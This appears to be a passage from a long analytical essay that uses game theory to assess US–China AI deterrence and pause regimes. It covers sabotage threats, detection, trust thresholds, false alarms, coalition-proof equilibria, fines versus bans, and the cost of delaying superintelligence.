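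Escalating in steps doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose stopping the racer is worth 40 to the threatener. A mild attack works half the time, at a loss of 15 to the threatener, while a drastic one works 90% of the time, at a loss of 40. The mild attack is worth making because its expected benefit is 20, but the racer still expects to gain 7.5 by racing. The drastic attack would deter the racer if it believed the threat, but the expected benefit to the threatener is only 36, less than the loss. MAIM needs at least one response that is both worth carrying out and strong enough to deter. MIRI acknowledges that smaller steps might show determination and make later threats more believable.

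Nuclear deterrence has the opposite weakness. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack can devastate the attacker, but retaliation is hard to justify because it won't undo the damage. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* recounts how the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem. Two enemies stand in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to light one, but either can increase the danger of an accident. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A MAIM attack is easier to justify because it might prevent the harm, but it is much less certain to work.

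Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and find that AI lacks some of them and may lack the rest. In a nuclear standoff, for example, an attack is unmistakable, its source is clear and retaliation is very likely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard because MAIM relies on pre-emption, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Pre-emption doesn't require weapons that survive a first strike, and a racer can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it. This answers the objections about retaliation and attribution, but a state must still recognise a dangerous project and stop it.

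Nobody knows how well sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney expect that states could rebuild or move their projects. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. They argue that frontier projects are large, expensive and poorly secured, and that protecting them would take significant time and effort and make their owners less competitive.

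MIRI thinks sabotage would probably only delay a project. Suppose a successful attack postpones the prize and cuts its value from 25 to 20. Racing then still yields 15 even if every attack succeeds. Delay also weakens the threatener's reason to attack, because the threatener will face the same danger again. If the threatener loses 15 by attacking, and a successful attack averts only 10 of its loss of 40, it is better off not attacking. The threat therefore works only if the delay is long or the threatener uses it to change the outcome.

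### Can states see the line?

MIRI sets seven conditions for successful deterrence. The dangerous action must be impossible without crossing a red line, and the threatener must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The threatener must also have the capability and the will to act, the threatened loss must exceed the potential gain, and the other side must respond to losses and gains.

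MIRI argues that an intelligence recursion comes too late to be a good red line, because a country might turn it into a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. An earlier line would be hard to draw, since a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research. States could also advance in small steps, none of which would seem serious enough to justify an attack.

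Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test exactly where that threshold lies. Similarly, laws can influence behaviour through vague words such as "reasonable".

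The comparison with infrastructure is only partly convincing. A country has little reason to damage a rival's power grid slightly more each month, but it benefits from every small improvement in its AI, so it always has a reason to move closer to a vague line. Regular talks could clarify the line, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose, but rivals would still have to know when a project had crossed it.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states would reliably detect a rival's AI progress. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to watch, but important advances may come from better algorithms. American policymakers said that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025. Work may also be spread across many sites, and a breakthrough may happen faster than spies can report it. More spying could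 raise tensions, because a rival can't easily tell whether a spy is checking on its progress or stealing its research.

In the running example, sabotage that works 90% of the time can deter only if the threatener also detects and attacks at least 89% of forbidden projects. If it misses one in eight, a state does better by racing. The threatener could also see a forbidden project where there is none. Arnold imagines China planning nationwide cloud computing and the United States mistaking the plan for a dash to superintelligence.

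Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a good argument for preferring MAIM to an uncontrolled race, but it doesn't help show that MAIM is an equilibrium, because a racer that expects to escape detection has the same incentive to race whatever causes the poor visibility.

Inspections could improve detection, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI sees this as circular, because without inspections a state can't tell when its rival has crossed the line, so it can't convincingly threaten to attack if that happens. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with ordinary espionage and gradually develop into verification. That could work if espionage is already good enough to make the early threats credible.

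MIRI would instead draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, but stopping development there would also mean giving up some useful AI.

### When sabotage is the equilibrium

In MAIM, a country avoids sabotage by showing restraint. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which restraint offers no such protection. In that game, mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

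Root then adds powerful new weapons from AGI, repeated interaction and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each makes the competition less stable. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repeated interaction can sustain restraint while AGI is still far off. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI.

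A threat of sabotage can deter a country from racing only if the rival making the threat is also likely to leave it alone when it shows restraint. Suppose a restrained country spends 5 on ordinary AI projects worth 8, for a profit of 3. That is better than racing, which brings −2.5 when the rival attacks with a 90% chance of success. But if the rival is just as likely to destroy the ordinary projects, restraint brings 0.1 × 8 − 5 = −4.2, and racing becomes the better choice.

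Tabletop exercises have produced something like this equilibrium. MIRI reports that players representing the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's projects in secret, and both keep developing AI, but more slowly. The author had not yet seen sabotage, or even a military strike, halt AI development in an exercise, but acknowledged that the sample was small.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a game in which governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Such games can reveal moves that a simple model omits, though players may take risks that real leaders would not.

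RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents initial observations and hypotheses from early plays of a game called Breakwater. RAND designed the game to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress, how beliefs about AI timelines affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. These questions bear directly on L and K, which are otherwise assumptions in the equilibrium test.

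### Vulnerability or reassurance

For MAIM to last, each country has to leave its AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting these projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But a country may gain by breaking this part of the regime. If protection cuts the success rate of sabotage from 90% to 70%, the expected payoff from racing rises from −2.5 to 2.5. A country that wants to race would therefore protect its project if the expense of protection reduced that payoff by less than 2.5.

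A rival might notice the protection being built and attack before it was finished, while sabotage still had a 90% chance of working. The risk of such an attack could deter the country from building it. But better security also keeps out thieves and terrorists, so the rival would have to decide whether an apparently defensive measure justified an attack.

Mazarr recommends the opposite of what MAIM requires. In his view, the Cold War was stable because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes part of the system. He would protect and disperse AI infrastructure, improve intelligence, continue investing in AI and have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would make a country fear immediate defeat.

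In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience and explicitly do not try to restrict the pace of AI progress. Resilience could reduce the danger of war by making attacks less useful. It would also remove the penalty that MAIM places on racing, so it is an alternative to a deterrence regime rather than a way to repair one. If Mazarr is wrong that progress will be gradual, resilience would protect every country, including one on its way to a decisive lead.

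Patell and Guest consider a different way to prevent attacks, in which the United States convinces its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This reduces L, the loss a rival expects if the United States wins. If sabotage costs 15 and works half the time, it is worthwhile only when it would avert a loss of more than 30. A rival that expected to lose 40 would no longer want to attack if it came to see more than a one-in-four chance that the winner would leave it alone.

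Such a promise has to be credible too. Patell and Guest warn that an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had overwhelming power. Even a sincere government might change its aims, or lose office to one with different aims. They therefore consider measures that would make domination difficult or impossible, though some depend on technology that does not yet exist. They think reassurance would be easier if rivals were already unsure whether domination was possible or whether the United States wanted it.

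Reassurance can also weaken MAIM. If a rival no longer fears American superintelligence enough to attack it, the United States has less reason to hold back. MAIM works only if each country believes both that restraint will keep it safe and that racing will bring an attack.

### How long could the threat last?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that MAIM would probably be temporary. Attacks on large data centres might slow the most advanced projects, but they wouldn't stop improvements in algorithms and hardware. Over time, developers could reach the same abilities with smaller or more distributed computing systems. Those would be harder to find and disable, so r would fall.

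K might rise at the same time. If AI makes projects much more resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the remaining threat may be an open military strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think relying on that threat would be dangerously unstable, because a government might fire missiles at a data centre it wrongly believed was training an advanced model.

The regime could weaken early if countries expect it to end. If both countries think sabotage will stop working in five years, an attack now may provide only five years of safety. That is worth less than preventing superintelligence permanently, so the threatening country may decide that an attack isn't worth risking a war. Shorter breakout times would make this worse, because an attack would have to come sooner to succeed.

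Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM should be temporary, delaying destabilising projects for some years while states build a verifiable regime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that the extra time could help researchers improve AI safety and societies prepare. But a standoff could also encourage countries to build power-seeking AI systems to prevail over a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether MAIM would reduce the overall risk from misaligned AI, and whether it would make nuclear escalation more likely than an AI race would.

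They think deterrence would be most worth considering if there were strong evidence that an AI catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was imminent. But they also argue that MAIM can work without a fight only if the main governments already believe in it. A government that waited for such evidence before making its threat might have little time to convince its rival that the threat was real.

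## Checking the regime against mistakes, distrust and joint deviation

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing course alone if it correctly expects the others to comply. A regime that has passed every test so far could still fail if governments doubt each other, disagree about the danger, punish a rival for something it did not do, or change course together.

### How much trust does restraint need?

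In the two-government example, a country gets 60 if both restrain and 34 if it restrains while its rival races. With a price of P on racing, it gets 66 − P by racing alone and 50 − P if both race. If a government thinks its rival will restrain with probability t, it expects

restraining: 60t + 34(1 − t) = 34 + 26t

racing: (66 − P)t + (50 − P)(1 − t) = 50 − P + 16t.

Restraint is at least as good when

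t ≥ (16 − P)/10.

At a price of 8, a government has to be at least 80% sure that its rival will show restraint before restraint is its own best choice. That threshold falls to 50% at a price of 11 and to zero at 16. Between 6 and 16, where both equilibria exist, each extra unit of price lowers the threshold by ten percentage points.

When a game has two equilibria, the safer one for players who are unsure of each other is called risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, it is the equilibrium whose action is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to restrain or race. At a price of 8, a government loses 8 by wrongly trusting its rival (34 instead of 42) but only 2 by wrongly distrusting it (58 instead of 60). Racing is therefore risk-dominant, even though both governments prefer mutual restraint. Restraint becomes risk-dominant once the price exceeds 11.

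The 10 in the formula is the catastrophe cost, c. Without a price, the trust needed is 16/c, which is 80% if c is 20 and 1.6% if c is 1,000, so a government that fears a large enough catastrophe needs only slight trust in its rival's restraint. The catastrophe cost cancels out, as it does in Tan's model, only if the government is certain its rival will race.

A small increase in suspicion can end a pact. Suppose each government thinks there is some chance that the other will race whatever happens. At a price of 8, the pact can survive if that chance is 19%, but not if it is 21%. At 21%, a government that would like to keep the pact races because it is only 79% sure that its rival is willing to keep it too. If the suspicions are accurate and independent, there is a 62% chance that both governments wanted to keep the pact.

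Promises of restraint do little to reduce distrust, because a government that plans to race also has reason to make them. At a price of 8, that government gets 58 if its rival restrains and 42 if its rival races. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part, even where a treaty would need no enforcement once each side was sure the other would restrain.

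Monitoring makes trust easier but doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both sides race. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a monitored pause between two countries and finds that this equilibrium remains even when the pause can be sustained. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and restraint are likewise both equilibria among firms at intermediate levels of risk. In their model, some of this overlap remains even if safety advances almost as fast as developers can.

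### When governments disagree about the danger

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, both countries judge the danger to be the same. Suppose instead that one government puts the cost of a catastrophe at 20 and the other at 2. The table compares them with a government that puts it at 10.

| Government's estimate of c | Gain from racing alone, without a price | Price needed for restraint if it trusts its rival | Trust needed at a price of 15 |
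|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −4 | None | 5% |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 10% |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 50% |

Without a price, the less worried government races whatever its rival does. The more worried one would keep a pact, but it can see that its rival won't, so it races too. If both held the average estimate of 11, a price above 5 would be enough to deter them. Their disagreement raises that threshold to 14, because the price must be high enough to deter the less worried government.

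A price of 10 would fail here, although it works when both governments put the cost at 10. The less worried government would race, because it would get 64 by racing alone and 60 by restraining. Its rival, expecting this, would also race, because it would get 30 by racing and 24 by restraining. A regime could charge the two governments different prices, but a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated is unlikely to accept the higher one.

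Persuasion can replace some of the punishment. Each unit that the less worried government adds to its estimate of the cost lowers the price needed to deter it by one unit, so convincing it that the cost is 10 rather than 2 would cut the price from 14 to 6. But it has reason to doubt a rival's warnings. Even a government that puts the cost at 2 would like the other to believe it is 20, because it gains if the other holds back. Evidence that the doubtful government can reproduce with its own models should be more persuasive.

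Governments can also be wrong about each other's views. If both put the cost at 20 but each thinks the other puts it at 2, both will race when there is no price. Both would have kept the pact if they had known each other's estimates.

### False alarms and forgiveness

Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence because countries that comply also risk the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 16 and inspectors catch half of all violators, so the price of racing (its expected penalty) is 8. If they also wrongly punish 5% of countries that comply, racing raises a country's chance of punishment by only 45 percentage points. The effective price falls to 7.2, and the trust needed rises from 80% to 88%.

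Mistakes are more damaging under grim trigger because a single false alarm sets off permanent punishment. If there is a 2% chance of a false alarm in each round, the chance of getting through 20 rounds without one is 0.98^20, or about 67%. The regime therefore has about a 33% chance of breaking down within 20 rounds, even if nobody cheats.

The classic treatment of this problem is Green and Porter's (1984) *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, which models a cartel whose firms agree to hold back production but can't see one another's output. They see only the market price, which may fall because a member cheated or because demand was weak. The firms keep to the agreement until the price falls below a trigger level, then compete for a fixed number of periods before returning to it. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The price wars are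 still necessary, because firms would profit from cheating if a low price had no consequences.

We can apply the same idea to the earlier repeated game with a 10% chance of AGI in each round. Suppose inspectors raise an alarm in 30% of rounds in which a country cheats and in 2% of rounds in which nobody does. A country that cheats for one round gains 6 if AGI arrives and 1 if it doesn't, which averages 1.5. Each round of mutual racing then leaves it 2.8 worse off than mutual restraint would. The table shows how the length of the punishment affects the pact.

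| Rounds of racing after an alarm | Expected cost of cheating once | Value of the pact to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | Pact fails |
| 2 | 1.3 | Pact fails |
| 3 | 1.8 | 85.7 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 84.1 |
| All later rounds | 6.0 | 82.7 |

Without false alarms, the pact would be worth 87 to each country, compared with 59 for racing throughout. Three rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating, and they waste much less than permanent punishment. But they leave little margin, since the expected loss from cheating is only 1.8 against a gain of 1.5. As AGI gets closer, the punishment has to last longer. If the chance of AGI in each round rises to 20%, it has to last four rounds. At 30% it has to last seven, and at 40% even permanent punishment fails to deter cheating.

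Another option is for the countries to act only when two independent inspections both raise an alarm. This cuts false alarms to 0.04% per round, but it also cuts the chance of catching a cheat to 9%. Permanent punishment still deters cheating, and the pact is worth 86.9. However, this version already fails when the chance of AGI reaches 20%. The two inspections may also make the same mistake, for example if they rely on the same faulty sensor.

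Checking an alarm also takes time, and Gan calculates how the time available shrinks during a pause. In the model, computing power keeps growing while both countries hold their AI capabilities still, so a country that secretly resumed development could catch up faster. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. In Gan's illustrative example, the pact holds only while the response window is at least 6.9 months, which is until about month 19. If governments spent two of those months confirming an alarm, the pact would fail sooner. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pact to about month 32, still well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China agreement.

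### How people behaved in an experimental race

These calculations assume that players work out their best responses. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. About 44% were from South Africa, and the average age was 28.5.

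Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A round paid 1 each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

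Unsafe development also carried a risk of a setback that would wipe out everything a player had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had developed unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

The table gives the expected payoffs for players who make the same choice every round, the trust that safe play would need under the test above, and what participants did.

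| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe against always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe against always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Trust needed for safe play | Impossible | 68% | 3% |
| Unsafe choices, from round two | 64% | 56% | 56% |

With only these two strategies, mutual safe play is an equilibrium once the maximum risk reaches 51.5%, and mutual unsafe play remains one up to 92.1%. Safe play becomes risk-dominant at about 66%. Participants facing a 90% risk should therefore have found it much easier to play safe than those facing 60%, but they made unsafe choices just as often. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted a difference before collecting the data but found none. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't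 predict their choices either.

The thresholds change when players can respond to each other. Always playing safe is then never an equilibrium, because a rival can play unsafe once, copy the safe player from then on, and win the race by half a step at little risk. At 90%, the only equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Against an unsafe rival, this strategy leaves the player half a step behind, where a setback can't happen.

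Participants seemed to respond to their rivals. In regressions that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their predictions failed, an unsafe choice by the rival roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose unsafely in the next round. The regression they had planned in advance showed a weaker effect, just short of statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is more fragile. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That effect was barely significant, and it lost significance when the regression left out players' first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

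The experiment is weak evidence about firms and states. Participants played for a few pounds, could not negotiate and faced no inspectors. Only the participant who took a risk bore the danger, whereas a company or country that loses the AI race would still suffer in a catastrophe, so a setback in the experiment resembles a fine on an unsafe winner more than the shared cost c. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that raising a penalty will change behaviour as predicted. Because every group faced the same competition, the experiment can't show how much less risk people would take without a rival.

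A player who races while behind is not necessarily making a mistake. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the lagging firm always races until it catches up, while the leader may pause to wait for its rival or for safety. A regime that treated all catching up as cheating would punish behaviour compatible with restraint at the frontier.

### Deviating together

The experiment kept players from making deals, but companies and governments talk to each other constantly. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players, not even all of them together, can make every member better off by jointly changing their choices while everyone else's stay the same. This test is demanding because an equilibrium can fail it over a deal that the members would immediately break.

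Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) proposed a weaker test in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* for players who can talk freely but can't make binding commitments. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group can profit from a self-enforcing joint deviation. A deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the coalition could gain by breaking from it in a way that is also self-enforcing.

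In the two-government example without a price, mutual racing brings each country 50. Both would get 60 if they agreed to restrain, so mutual racing is not a strong equilibrium. It is coalition-proof, however, because either country would break that agreement to get 66. At any price above 6, neither would break the agreement, so mutual racing is no longer coalition-proof. Talks can then end a race, provided that each government trusts the other enough to act on the agreement.

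Talks can also end restraint, because developers might lobby together for repeal. The two developers in the first example would not want repeal, since each gets 3 under mutual restraint and 1 in an unrestricted race. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers may want it. Suppose both developers' profits grow by 20% a year if they race, and by 10% if they advance only as fast as safety does. If they start level with each other and with safety, both prefer racing unless it brings a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 10% a year.

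Developers have to organise to win repeal, even when it would benefit all of them. Suppose repeal would be worth $6 billion to each of five developers, and each $1 billion that a developer spends on lobbying adds eight percentage points to the chance of repeal. A developer acting alone would spend $1 billion for an expected benefit of $0.48 billion, so it doesn't lobby. If all five spend $1 billion, each has an expected benefit of $2.4 billion. The regime is therefore not a strong equilibrium. But each developer would do better to let the others pay, so the lobbying deal is not self-enforcing and the regime can still be coalition-proof.

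That protection disappears if repeal becomes much less likely when one developer drops out. If five developers lobbying together have a 40% chance of repeal and four have only 10%, a developer that leaves the group saves $1 billion but loses $1.8 billion in expected benefits. All five then keep lobbying, and the regime fails the coalition-proof test too.

The other threat is that the two governments might agree to drop the limit. They would not in the basic example, because mutual racing is worth 10 less to each than mutual restraint. But if racing also brings a country 12 from earlier products and growth, racing alone is worth 78. The regime is still a Nash equilibrium, since a price of 20 cuts that to 58, below the 60 from mutual restraint. It fails both tests of joint deviation, however, because each government gets 62 if both drop the limit and waive the penalties, and neither would then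 go back to restraining alone, which brings 34.

In this example, the governments jointly drop the limit when both think speed is worth more than c. If one of them puts c at 20, it will refuse. The government that fears catastrophe least determines the price needed to prevent cheating, but the one that fears it most can block a joint repeal. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, both sides prefer mutual racing only if winning would help them more than losing would hurt them and the danger is very low. If winning is worth 10, losing −6 and doom −90, the chance of doom has to be below about 2%.

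Governments may also drop a limit that protects their own citizens. Roussel and colleagues note that their model leaves out a ruling party's competition to stay in power. Two leaders facing elections or slow growth might both gain from faster development before its dangers appear, and neither would have to count the harm to countries outside the deal.

The same problem affects punishment after a false alarm. Both governments know that the alarm is probably false, and both would gain by skipping the three rounds of racing. If they expect to skip them every time, an alarm has no consequences and each can gain by cheating. Requiring the accused country to compensate its accuser would give the accuser a reason to insist on the penalty, but also a reason to invent violations. Paying the money to other countries would avoid both problems, as long as those countries did not control the inspectors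 and the two governments could not take the money back.

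## Judging whether the equilibrium is worth having

A regime that survived distrust, false alarms and joint lobbying would be very hard to remove. Its stability would be an advantage only if the regime did more good than harm, and an equilibrium can be terrible. Schelling (1978), in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, gives the example of a hanged man, whose body is in equilibrium once it stops swinging.

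### How bad outcomes last

Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both situations that Abraham and colleagues analyse, whether the first-mover advantage outweighs the danger or the reverse. The mutual sabotage that Root describes is another bad equilibrium.

The folk theorem implies that the threat of later punishment can sustain bad outcomes as well as good ones. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* gives an extreme example. In every round, 100 people who dislike heat each set a dial between 30 and 100, and the average setting becomes the room's temperature. If they played only once, everyone would choose 30. But suppose everyone expects a setting of 99, and expects all the others to switch to 100 for good if anyone deviates. Someone who turns their dial down to 30 cools the room to 98.3 for one round, but can never get it below 99.3 afterwards, so everyone staying at 99 is a Nash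 equilibrium.

One reader objected that the threat isn't credible, because people already facing 100 forever would gain by turning their own dials down. A shorter punishment avoids this problem. Everyone sets their dial to 100 for one round and then returns to 99, but they repeat the punishment if anybody refuses to take part. Refusing makes the current round 0.7 degrees cooler but the next one a degree hotter, so people who care almost as much about the next round as the current one will take part.

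Another reader simulated players who tended to copy successful strategies, and in all ten runs everyone ended up at 30. Those players began with random strategies, so the result is weak evidence about whether people who started at 99 could escape. A third reader suggested that such an equilibrium might begin as a sensible rule whose purpose later disappeared. A limit on AI could outlast its purpose in the same way. If new evidence showed that training above the limit was safe, each government might still keep to it for fear that the others would punish the first to break it.

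### A stable regime that leaves both sides worse off

A change is a Pareto improvement if someone gains from it and no one loses. In the two-government example, moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint raises both payoffs from 50 to 60, so it is a Pareto improvement. But in the model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI is worth the same however soon it arrives, so waiting lowers no one's payoff.

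Suppose instead that AGI arrives earlier if either country races, and that this is worth 15 to each of them (an illustrative figure). Both racing then gives them 65 each, while both restraining still gives them 60. A country that races alone gets 81 before the price is subtracted, so any price above 21 makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. It is also the only equilibrium, because a country whose rival races gets 49 by restraining and, after the price is subtracted, less than 44 by racing. Without the regime, both countries would race and get 65 instead of 60, so abolishing it would be a Pareto improvement.

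The table shows how the comparison changes with the value of earlier AGI.

| Value of earlier AGI to each country | Both race, no penalty | Both restrain | Price needed for restraint | Better for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 | 6 | Restraint |
| 5 | 55 | 60 | 11 | Restraint |
| 15 | 65 | 60 | 21 | Racing |
| 30 | 80 | 60 | 36 | Racing |

A price of 40 would pass the equilibrium test in every row. Whether the regime is worth having depends on whether earlier AGI is worth more than the catastrophe cost, which is 10 here.

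Abraham and colleagues mention a "reverse" prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint is the only equilibrium although both players would prefer that they both race. They consider it unrealistic for AGI. But a penalty can create much the same situation if delay is worse than the danger it avoids.

### How much might delay cost?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a strong case that delay is expensive. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that remained under control might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If they instead kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

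(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, x would have to be below a third.

Average life expectancy is a poor guide at such extreme odds. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages 42 years, but few people would accept a 97% chance of immediate death to get it. Bostrom's more detailed models include safety research, discounting and the possibility that extra years matter less to people who already have many. When waiting makes AI safer, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, though it is longer if the initial danger is very high and safety improves slowly. Under many of his assumptions, he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

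Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes the benefits of well-aligned AGI less likely, though they accept that getting those benefits sooner is better, other things being equal. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next arrives. Alignment also wouldn't prevent misuse, preventive war or a gradual transfer of power to machines. In the example, if these dangers raised the catastrophe cost from 10 to 30, restraint would be better unless earlier AGI was worth more than 30.

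In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race could prevent him from reaching 65. People alive today who care only about their own survival can therefore disagree about speed because they disagree about the danger.

### Should the fine equal the harm or stop everything?

Hanson bases the fine for an offence on the harm it does, and in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* he adds the cost of enforcement, so that on average the offender and its insurer pay for both in full. A developer facing such a fine could still go ahead with a project worth more than its expected harm, whereas a prohibitive fine would stop the project.

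The table compares the two approaches for three illustrative projects, in billions of dollars, ignoring enforcement costs.

| Project | Gain | Expected harm | Fine equal to the harm | Fine that stops everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 5 | 1 | Goes ahead | Stopped |
| Medium model | 20 | 8 | Goes ahead | Stopped |
| Large model | 20 | 60 | Stopped | Stopped |
| Total net benefit | | | 16 | 0 |

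With no fine, all three would go ahead, for a net loss of 24. A fine equal to the harm prevents this loss without stopping the two useful projects, which is the best argument for it. The state only has to estimate the harm, and the developer, which usually knows more about the gain, decides whether the project is worth it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warns that selfish actors who want to survive should be willing to take larger gambles, which is a reason to charge them for the risk they impose on others.

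The main practical objection is that the state may underestimate the harm. If it put the large model's expected harm at $15 billion instead of $60 billion, that project would go ahead too, and the result would be as bad as having no fine. With these figures, a ban is better than a fine if the chance of that mistake is above 40%. If the large model's true expected harm were $1,620 billion, a ban would be better if the chance were above 1%.

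The strongest argument for prohibition is that nobody can pay for an irreversible catastrophe afterwards. A state could collect the fine in advance, but after extinction no one would be left to compensate. Extinction is also hard to price by multiplying a standard value per life, such as $10 million, by the number of people, because such values describe what people accept for small risks. Someone who would take $10 for an extra one-in-a-million chance of death probably wouldn't sell their life for $10 million. Small risks also accumulate. If 50 projects each carried an independent 1% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would be about 61%.

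A government can lift a ban if AI turns out to be safe, but it cannot reverse extinction. One reply is that delay also causes irreversible losses. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, and no later decision could bring back those whom AI would have saved. That is a serious argument for making a ban as short as possible. But the survivors of a delay can still choose to build AI, which nobody could do after extinction.

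The two approaches differ less for very dangerous projects. If a project had a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing extinction, a fine equal to the harm would be larger than anyone could pay, so the state would have to stop the project some other way. The main disagreement is about projects that look fairly safe, and whether anyone's estimate of their risk is good enough to rely on.

### Costs that the payoff table leaves out

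More than six billion people live in neither the United States nor China, so a bargain that improves both governments' payoffs may harm most of the world. If both countries gained 5 by racing but exposed everyone else to a catastrophe risk equivalent to a loss of 20, racing would no longer be a Pareto improvement once outsiders were counted. Outsiders might also lose from restraint, especially in countries where many people die of diseases that better AI could help cure.

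Counting the interests of future generations can also reverse the verdict. Bostrom considers only people alive now and leaves possible future people for later work. He notes that earlier research, including his own, shows that even a very long delay can be best when future people are included, if it makes extinction less likely. A pause that is too long for people alive now could therefore still be too short for their descendants.

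Heavy fines can also deter useful research, as Extinction Bounties acknowledges. The problem gets worse when a state makes up for poor detection with larger fines. Suppose courts wrongly convict 5% of researchers whose lawful work comes close to a vague line. A fine of 50 with a 50% chance of catching offenders deters them as much as a fine of 250 with a 10% chance. But a researcher doing such lawful work expects to lose 2.5 in the first case and 12.5 in the second. If a safety project is worth 5 to the researcher, the larger fine stops it, even if it would be worth 100 to everyone else. A clearer line, or official approval before the work starts, would reduce this loss.

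Somebody also has to watch the chips, the data centres and the people who work there. Under Hanson's system, insurers and clients would negotiate much of this surveillance privately. A researcher who couldn't otherwise afford insurance might have to let the insurer read their messages, even if no law required it. Hanson counts what insurers and bounty hunters spend as part of the harm of an offence, but loss of privacy is harder to price.

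Enforcers gain power over everyone they inspect. A government that could stop every forbidden project might make an exception for its own, or use inspections to steal from rivals. Hanson warns that officials who set fines and bounties have a dangerous incentive if they can also spend the proceeds, though he thinks modern governments can keep the two roles apart. Abuse can even make a regime more stable, because enforcers who profit from the abuse have another reason to preserve the regime.

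### The risk of accidents in a standoff

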